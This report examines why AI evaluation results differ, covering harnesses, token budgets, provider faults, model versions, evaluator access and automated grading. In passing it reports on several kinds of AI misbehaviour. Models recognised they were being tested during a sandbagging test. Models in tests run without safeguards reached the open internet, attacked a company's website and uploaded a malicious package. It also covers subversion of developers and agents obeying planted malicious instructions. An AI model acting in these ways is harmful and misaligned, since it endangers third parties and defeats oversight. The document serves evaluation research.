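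The HAL team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or the standard harness may have contained detailed instructions that helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of the same model, Opus 4.5, in Claude Code and in METR's own ReAct harness, and found no real difference. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. If Claude Code were a much better harness for Opus 4.5, it should have helped on METR's software tasks too. The CORE-Bench gap may therefore be due at least as much to a weak standard harness as to a strong commercial one, although the tasks also differ.

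Starace tested the effect more systematically, running five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general office and research tasks. The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, while GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 to 6 points. Starace had instead predicted that the harness would matter less for more capable models.

The 28-point gap is less certain than it looks. A software defect spoiled some of the runs, and the gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct harness also had different tools from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how each harness organised the work. Starace's measure is the best of three scores minus the worst, so chance alone would produce some gap for every model and could easily account for GPT-5.5's 4 points.

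Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed HAL's results for 18 models. Changing the harness substantially reordered the models on most benchmarks, but their order largely held on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. After adjusting for cost and benchmark, they found that the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. That comparison depends on which harnesses HAL included, and most of those were built for a single benchmark. The results are therefore better evidence that harness effects differ between models than that harnesses generally matter more than models.

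### Token budgets

UK AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from attempts in which models could use up to 100 million tokens each. Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit.

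OpenAI's playbook cites a UK AISI finding that performance on this kind of test improves by "up to 59%" when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The figure is almost certainly a relative gain. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average at 100 million tokens, so it could not have gained 59 percentage points. Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps, so it could have gained 59 points only if it had completed about three steps at 10 million tokens. A rise from 10 steps to 16, for example, would be a relative gain of 60% but a gain of only 19 percentage points.

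In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and the security company Irregular report a similar effect on shorter hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, which adds up over many tasks and repetitions.

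Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI estimated the best models' time horizon, the length of hacking task they complete 80% of the time, at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Lyptus Research separately found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder.

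Extra tokens help much less on some other tests. McFadyen and colleagues extended the budgets that evaluators usually allow on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
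| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The two programming benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. UK AISI separately reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks, but it measures that gain from a budget of 1 million tokens rather than from their usual budgets. On HealthBench, more tokens made almost no difference even though the usual budget is tiny. UK AISI suggests that extra budget helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

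METR's results also suggest that larger token budgets eventually stop helping. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the preliminary time horizon hardly changed. Evaluators can check whether a budget was large enough by plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

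### Computing resources

An agent that writes and runs programs needs memory and processor time as well as tokens, and evaluators enforce limits on these resources differently. Anthropic found that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard, even though it had used the recommended memory and processor limits. Its system stopped tasks as soon as they exceeded those limits, while the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed them briefly.

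*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports Anthropic's runs of the benchmark at six resource levels, with the same model, harness and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with strict enforcement of the recommended allowance. Up to about three times that allowance, extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, they helped the model solve more tasks. Between three times the allowance and no limit, successes rose by almost 4 points, while crashes fell by only 1.6.

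For example, one task asks the AI model to fit a statistical model to data. Some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages, which works if there is plenty of memory but fails during installation if there isn't. Others code the mathematics from scratch and succeed either way. A tight memory limit therefore favours models that use little memory, while a loose one favours models that make good use of memory-intensive tools.

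The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their resources. It has also seen success rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it hasn't measured this formally. A developer can reserve machines for its own tests, which outside evaluators cannot easily do.

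### A fixed harness or the strongest one

Evaluators disagree about which of these set-ups should determine a model's score. Some give every model the same harness and budget, while others look for the set-up in which each model does best.

UK AISI uses different token limits for different purposes. To track progress in hacking over time, it gives every model a simple harness and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that these settings understate what the models can do. It keeps the limit partly because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for a time horizon to be calculated. For its simulated networks, where it wants to know how far an attack could get, it allows forty times as many tokens.

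METR uses the same tasks, scoring and statistical method for every model in a batch, but it chooses a harness to suit each model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small development set to choose the harness and fix spurious failures. They then run each main task six times and check that the token budget was sufficient. Because they choose the harness using separate tasks, a lucky result on the main set cannot influence the choice.

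A fixed approach still has to change when its tasks become too easy. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, moved from its own software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect, and then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. It also ran some models on the old tasks in the new software, which lets readers separate the effects of the two changes.

| 50% time horizon (minutes) | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Inspect |
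|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

For o3, the new software lowered the estimate by 17% and the new tasks then raised it by 55%. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random noise. In a task-by-task comparison, however, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to the harness.

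The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, which were very wide. Even the improved margin for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days by the old measurements and every 131 days by the new ones. If METR had published new figures only for new models, readers would have mistaken part of the change in measurement for progress. A later correction to METR's statistical method lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

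OpenAI argues that the choice of harness should depend on the claim being made. It accepts a shared harness for comparing models and cites METR's time horizons as an appropriate example. For a claim about capability, it wants the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use, and it calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". It also says that evaluators should report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when their budget runs out.

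The argument has merit, but OpenAI is one of the companies being tested, and Codex, which it asks outside evaluators to use at least as a baseline, is its own product. A higher score may help to sell a model. In tests of dangerous abilities, developers have an incentive to prefer a low score, since a high one can oblige them to add safeguards. Codex raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models in CAIS's test but gave GPT-5 no advantage in METR's, so an evaluator would do better to try it alongside other harnesses than to assume it is the strongest.

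Tuning a harness for each model creates problems of its own. Epoch warns that evaluators may fit the harness to the benchmark, which raises the score without improving ability elsewhere. It is also hard to put equal effort into each model's harness. Starace notes that METR, in its original time-horizon study, spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two models and less on the others. A model that received less attention might look weaker for that reason alone.

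Some proposed solutions combine the two approaches. Gundlach and colleagues suggest measuring maximum capability by running every model in several harnesses and taking the best result. This works if the evaluator chooses the harnesses in advance and gives each model the same number of tries, although the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. McFadyen and colleagues prefer to plot success against tokens used, over the same range of budgets for every model. Readers can then compare models at any budget in that range and see which ones were still improving. The curve removes the need to pick a single arbitrary budget, but evaluators still have to choose a harness.

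### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that its environment is a test, and practice environments often differ from real ones in ways that a capable model might notice. UK AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that would be cautious on a real network may not be cautious on these, so an evaluator with a more realistic network could observe different behaviour from the same model.

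Whether a model realises it is being tested may depend on the harness as well as on the model and the task. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, the model often finished with a short report to a user who did not exist, offering to do further work. METR took this as a sign that the model did not realise it was in a fully automated test. Codex is built for conversation with a programmer, and METR thought the lack of any reply might have put the model in an unfamiliar situation.

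In Apollo Research's sandbagging test, GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 52% of samples. OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a related task about strategic deception. Because its performance hardly dropped, the test doesn't settle whether awareness changes behaviour.

A better test would give the model several versions of the same questions that differed only in realism, and check whether its answers changed along with how often it wrote that it might be in a test. This could still miss cases where the model detects a test but doesn't mention it.

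Apollo could report the 52% only because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning. An evaluator without that access would have seen only the near-perfect scores.

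## The model version served and the access granted

Two evaluators can use the same prompts and settings and still test different systems under the same model name. A name usually covers several saved versions of a model, and the companies that run the model for customers set it up differently. Developers also give evaluators different levels of access. Some evaluators can use only the public service, while a few now work on site at the developer.

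### One name, several systems

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. Evaluators who test before release often receive a checkpoint, and the developer may continue training afterwards. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its reasoning model o3 as well as the final launch candidates. A pre-release finding about "o3" could therefore describe a version that was never released to customers.

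A model can also change while keeping the same name. Developers often update a model after launch, and many offer both a dated version that stays fixed and an undated name that points to the newest version. An evaluator who requests the undated name in March and again in June may get two different models.

Safeguards also cause evaluations to disagree. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but the released version refuses 25 of those 60. A government institute testing a copy without the safeguards would report 60%, while a university team using the public service would report 35%. The first figure measures what the model can do, and the second measures what an ordinary customer can get from it without trying to defeat the safeguards.

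*Quantisation* is harder to notice. It means storing a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, with fewer digits, which can save a company memory and money. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 at 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove the change. According to Epoch AI, the methods for detecting quantisation from outside require a correctly installed local copy of the model, knowledge of the provider's software and control over settings that not all providers expose.

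These differences matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, so many competing companies, known as providers, run the same model and sell access to it.

### Epoch AI's provider experiment

To measure the effect, Epoch ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and kept everything else the same. It averaged four runs for each combination of model and provider. When a request failed, Epoch retried it up to three times and counted the question as wrong if every retry failed.

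Scores differed between providers for every model. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that Epoch tested through 15 providers, had the widest spread that The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports from Epoch's charts. It scored around 80% with the best provider and below 40% with the worst. Chance cannot account for this gap, because two four-run averages would usually fall within about 2 points of each other if answers varied as much as in the earlier worked example with 198 questions.

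Epoch traced much of the variation to specific faults.

| Fault | Providers affected |
|---|---|
| Rate limits: the provider rejects requests that arrive too quickly | Fireworks (through OpenRouter), GMICloud, Mancer, Parasail, DeepInfra, SiliconFlow |
| Empty or cut-off answers, although the output limit was not reached | AtlasCloud, Mancer, Fireworks (through OpenRouter) |
| Output limit lower than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendly, Cerebras |
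| Output limit too low for the test | Novita, SiliconFlow, Cerebras |
| Reasoning setting has no effect | Amazon Bedrock (through OpenRouter) |

Few of these faults involve the model's knowledge of science. If a model gets 80% right when its full answers arrive, a provider that loses half the answers will lower the score to 40%. The lowest scores for GLM-4.6 probably mean that about half its answers went missing or arrived incomplete.

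Output limits matter most for reasoning models. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, so Epoch dropped the providers that allowed fewer. An evaluator who did not know this could have published results from those providers.

The route to a provider can matter as much as the provider. Fireworks was among the best for GLM-4.6 when Epoch connected to it directly, at around 80%. Through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, it returned rate-limit errors and cut-off answers. (OpenRouter paid for the experiments on its platform, and Epoch says it kept full editorial control.)

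The ignored reasoning setting is more worrying than the rate limits, which are easier to notice because rejected requests leave errors in the log. In the Bedrock case, the reasoning effort setting did not get through correctly from OpenRouter, and gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator could easily have concluded that extra reasoning does not help this model.

A careful evaluator would not publish a gap of 40 points, because most failed requests are visible and can be run again. Counting errors as wrong answers suited Epoch's comparison of providers, but for its regular benchmark results Epoch makes sure that no errors remain, except in pathological cases. Leaving out the failed questions instead of rerunning them would make the test too easy, because cut-offs mainly affect long answers and models tend to write longest on the hardest questions.

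Provider bugs affect new models most. Epoch found providers noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6 than the more established Qwen3, and says such bugs usually disappear over time. But independent evaluators want to publish soon after a release, when the bugs are most common.

The developer's own service is the obvious reference, but Epoch notes that it often gives weaker guarantees of data security, so an evaluator with a private test may not want to send its questions there. Evaluators try third-party providers until they can reproduce a known score. This catches broken connections, but if an evaluator keeps adjusting until the score matches the developer's figure, the match is no longer independent confirmation.

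Even with the right provider, the programming interface can change the result. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench through its own interface than through Chat Completions, the widely used interface that OpenAI introduced. In tau-bench, a model serves a simulated customer over many turns. A likely reason is that Chat Completions does not carry the model's earlier reasoning from one turn to the next, so the model has to work out its plan again each time. OpenAI reports a much smaller gain, up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, from its own newer interface. The MiniMax figure comes from the developer and concerns one benchmark, but it is larger than most of the harness effects described earlier. An evaluator who used Chat Completions for every model, to treat them all equally, would have recorded the lower score for MiniMax's model.

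### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute of this kind began in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had secretly funded the benchmark's development, which gave outsiders another reason to want the figure checked.

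Epoch suggested at the time that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's figure probably came from an early set of 180 problems, and Epoch used a later set of 290.

The change in the question set can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 were solved. If the later set contained all 180 and the model failed all 110 added problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The change could then account for at most 10 of the 15 points, and probably fewer, since the model could probably solve some of the added problems.

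Differences in test-time compute could plausibly explain the rest of the gap. OpenAI had said that the high figure came from aggressive test-time compute, and its December chart also showed a lower figure close to Epoch's. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, larger token budgets also raised newer models' FrontierMath scores.

The foundation ARC Prize had tested o3 on its own set of puzzles in December. In April, it said that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested, and that every released setting used less computing power than the tested one. OpenAI staff said they had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use.

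Both figures may therefore have been reported honestly. The mistake was to treat "o3" as a single model, which OpenAI's announcement encouraged by describing a model that customers could not yet buy. How much each cause contributed is still unknown, because separating them would require running the December model on Epoch's problems with Epoch's settings, and OpenAI never released that model.

Epoch points out that OpenAI ran o3 on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of problems with its infrastructure, a mismatch that has drawn less notice. The 23 missing tasks could change the full score by at most 4.6 points, but that is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

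### What evaluators need to see

The simplest difference in access is when evaluators get the model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo argues that this is too late for some of the most serious risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do harm during that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends heavily on the company's own monitoring, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator asking for more access, but its point about internal use is hard to dispute.

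Starting early gives the evaluator more time, but the model may change before release. Testing both an early checkpoint and the launch candidate solves this problem if the second round repeats enough of the first round's tests to reveal any change.

Testing a model without its safeguards is risky. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's models reached the open internet in tests run without the cyber safeguards of the released products. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. All of these tests came from the same outside partner. Incidents like these give a developer a legitimate reason to provide models without safeguards only to evaluators whose test environments it trusts, and the evaluators it turns away will measure lower scores on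 the same tasks.

Reading a model's reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets a score, as it did in Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. This let METR apply the same process to all four companies within a month, which is rare.

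Access to documents and conversations with staff matters when an evaluation covers the company as well as the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public material behind an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report. METR had a draft of the company's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic removed from the public one. An evaluator with only the public report would have been judging different evidence.

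Finally, evaluators need permission to publish their findings, because an evaluator who finds a serious problem but cannot describe it will appear to agree with one who found nothing.

### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement first, on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

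Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot ask its examiners to leave, Anthropic hosts METR voluntarily.

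The company's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. If one of them doesn't report a risk, that is therefore weaker evidence that the risk is absent than if METR doesn't report it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works on an agreed subject. The two not yet mentioned in this report are Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

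| Arrangement | Subject | Terms that affect the published result |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; redactions only in agreed categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developer covertly, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI must confirm what staff said, or Apollo must establish it independently |
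| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo also says that OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

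Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed published terms. The access lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI approves the individual staff members. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, and the complete report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

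Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the November agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. He welcomes the agreements and thinks the choice of evaluators is good, but he describes Goodfire's role as closer to contract work than to outside assessment.

OpenAI's rule about staff conversations is probably the most important of these terms. It protects against hearsay, since an employee may be wrong or guessing. But if an engineer tells Apollo about a failure that left no record, OpenAI can also keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined, so readers would know that something was left out without knowing what it was.

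Terms also change between the same evaluator and company. For METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas three weeks earlier it had announced that redactions would be limited to narrow categories.

### When withheld evidence changes the conclusion

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much access can matter, because METR has repeatedly seen both the public and the private evidence. In October 2025, METR (2025) read the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, along with further material the company supplied in writing and in conversation. The public version lacked some detail, but METR judged the redactions justified on balance.

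A year later, in October 2026, METR reached a different result when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's newer risk report that dealt with misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Some of the examples it saw were absent from the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still broadly accepted the company's overall estimate of the risk. But an equally competent evaluator working only from the published report would have rated the monitoring more highly, and a better method would not have removed the difference.

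Outsiders know which direction the examples pointed, but they cannot judge how serious the examples were or whether METR gave them the right weight.

In the November assessment, METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year, by contrast, METR stated that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Two reports from the same evaluator can therefore look equally authoritative even when readers have very different amounts of evidence for checking them.

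### Whether more access gives better evidence

Some commentators doubt that access deserves so much attention, as in Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Evaluators partly agree. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

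The objection is right about the amount of material. Even though METR had deep access for its November assessment, much of what it saw remained ambiguous. More documents of the same kind would probably not have helped, but a controlled experiment might have.

Apollo proposes starting with a specific claim by the developer and trying to prove it false. Its work at OpenAI follows this plan, and one of the claims it tests is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single genuine attempt would disprove that claim, but finding none proves much less. If an evaluator reads 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Across 100 million transcripts, that would allow up to 30,000 attempts.

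Important cases can be so rare that a sample misses them. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet and found four models that had done so. If ten runs in that collection showed this behavior, a random sample of 10,000 would have about one chance in 5,000 of including any of them. An evaluator with a sample could report in good faith that there was no problem, while one with the full logs and good search tools could find it. For a question like this, the answer depends largely on how much access the evaluator has, but only if the evaluator knows how to search.

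So the objection shows that access is not enough, but access can still be necessary. To test claims about a model's ability on a public benchmark, an evaluator needs little more than a correctly configured copy and a sufficient budget. But even an expert evaluator cannot settle claims about training, internal use or monitoring from outside.

Access also gives evaluators who hope to be invited back a reason to be gentle. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering findings, including through funding that continues afterwards. It also asks for access equal to that of highly privileged employees and for redactions limited to a few critical interests. Transluce's terms at OpenAI do not fully meet either of these last two conditions.

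### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a network of outside evaluators. In December 2025 the Forum published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist. AEF-1 is meant to show readers the conditions under which an evaluator worked.

The checklist's independence criteria require that the tested company did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. The checklist also covers whether anyone on the evaluation works for the tested company or a direct competitor at the same time.

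The Forum's letter cites early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Transluce used the standard for an evaluation of how models respond to users' mental health problems, and will use it to document its work at OpenAI. METR used it for the *Frontier Risk Report*. All three are evaluators, and one of them chairs the body that wrote the standard, so their adoption is little evidence of whether developers will accept its conditions when doing so is inconvenient.

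Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the rules on conflicts of interest have many gaps. The employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, whereas the journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points out that METR's checklist for its November assessment recorded no simultaneous employment, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. His source is METR's own disclosures, so METR had not hidden the talks, but no question on the checklist would have revealed them.

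The rule on control has a similar gap, because it covers the tested company but not its rivals. Goodfire is assessing OpenAI, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not rule out the assessment. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

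Bak-Coleman identifies real gaps in disclosure that would be easy to fix, though his tone is hostile and his examples don't show that any findings were distorted. OpenAI's protocol for its embedded assessors already provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

### Results that nobody else can repeat

Confidential access largely prevents other teams from testing whether a result is reproducible. A second team would need the same checkpoint, which the developer may have replaced or deleted, and permission to read the same logs. If the first team's evidence is redacted, the second team may not know what to request.

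Developers have reasons for confidentiality beyond self-interest. Anthropic says that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Outsiders then have to trust a few people's judgement because they cannot repeat the check themselves, and that trust is harder to justify when the same few organisations do most of the evaluations. METR, for example, now has teams or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

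One partial remedy is to give several evaluators access and let them compare findings. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to do this and to encourage evaluators to say publicly where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. OpenAI has given four evaluators access, but with different questions. METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, and Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion. Their findings may overlap, but neither evaluation repeats the other. To measure reproducibility, OpenAI would have to give two teams the same checkpoint and the same question, and keep them from communicating until both had finished.

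Companies could also preserve the checkpoints and logs behind each published finding, so that a later team could rerun a sample of the work under the same confidentiality rules. Transluce's agreement allows it to publish results only about released models. As a side effect, other evaluators will be able to partly check those results by testing the same models, though without the raw reasoning and internal tests that Transluce saw.

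## Automated scoring and AI judges

Two evaluators can give the same model outputs different scores because they grade them differently. They may extract different answers from those outputs, run different tests or use different AI judges.

### Answer extraction

Most question-and-answer tests use a program to search the model's text for a final answer and compare it with a key. The program usually looks for a fixed pattern, such as the words "answer is" followed by a letter. If the model writes "I would go with B" instead, the program does not find the answer.

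*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the effect of answer extraction alone. A small Qwen model answered each of 1,319 school mathematics problems once, and the same saved text was scored with three extraction rules. Accuracy was 90.4% with a rule that took the last number, 87.9% with a rule that accepted only a number after a set marker, and 54.6% with a rule that looked for certain phrases or an equals sign. The third rule probably picked up intermediate results, since worked solutions contain many equals signs.

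Extraction faults affect some models more than others. *ABCD* (2026) reports that the standard pattern for extracting answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, matched over 95% of most models' outputs but only 70–80% of the outputs of two DeepSeek models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test based on linguistics-olympiad problems, better parsing raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 but didn't change the scores of models with tidy outputs. Some faults depend on the language of the answer. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines public scoring code that treats every full stop as a decimal point, so it would read the German "1.000", a thousand, as 1. A parsing fault also caused Singapore's low mathematics score in the 2024 joint test.

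Evaluators also have to decide how to score responses that contain no readable answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test on which a Gemma model gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. The model scores 100% if the evaluator leaves out unreadable answers and 0.2% if the evaluator counts them as wrong. Another benchmark left out unreadable answers when scoring a task on rating software flaws, which affected nine of ten models. Giving those answers the worst possible mark lowered the affected models' scores by a median of 56 points.

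When a grader cannot extract an answer from a response, the model may be at fault. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts these cases as errors, on the grounds that following a format is part of using a language well. With the same instruction, extraction failed on 98% of one small model's Korean responses and 13% of its English ones. A better procedure recovered roughly half of the Korean answers, and the rest of the responses contained no valid answer. The original score therefore reflected both a grading fault and a real weakness in the model.

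Many evaluators now have a language model find the answer in each response and use pattern matching only as a fallback. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) extracted answers from 99.9% of about 102,000 responses this way, leaving so few that how they are scored hardly matters.

### Test suites

For programming tasks, the grader usually runs the model's code. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, it applies the model's change to a software project and runs a set of tests. Some of the tests failed before the change and should now pass, while others should still pass.

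When code is scored by running tests, the result covers only what the test writers thought to check. A test that requires a particular error message will reject a correct repair that words the message differently, and a suite that doesn't include an empty list will accept a repair that crashes on one. Two evaluators who write separate suites for the same task can therefore disagree about the same code.

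Programs can also check an agent's actions. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. In simulated banking, travel and office systems, programs checked whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the attacker's instruction. *ASPI* used AI judges only to study how the failures happened.

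### What a judge receives and returns

Evaluators often use another language model to judge things that no simple program can check, such as whether medical advice is suitably cautious or whether a reply to a dangerous request would help someone cause harm. People can make these judgments too, but they are slow and expensive. The judge model receives the output, usually with the original request and a rubric, and returns a label or a number, sometimes with a short explanation.

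AI judges differ in how much information they receive. One prompt from published safety research contains only the model's response and an instruction to rate its harmfulness from 1 to 5. The judge in *ASPI* receives the user's task, the attacker's goal and the full record of the agent's actions. It returns one of five labels, including "full compliance", "partial compliance" and "ignored", with supporting evidence.

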